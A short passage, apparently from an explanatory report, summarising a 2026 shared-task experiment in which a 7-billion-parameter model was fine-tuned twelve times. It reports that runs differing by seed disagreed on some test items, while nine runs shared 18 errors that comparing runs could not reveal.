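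*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found both patterns in one experiment. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model twelve times, with three seeds for each of four training-set sizes. The runs got about 40 of 1,000 test items wrong on average, and runs that differed only in the seed disagreed on 16 to 32 items. The nine runs at three of the four sizes all failed on the same 18 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Comparing the runs could help a developer find the items on which they disagreed, but not the 18 that all nine got wrong.
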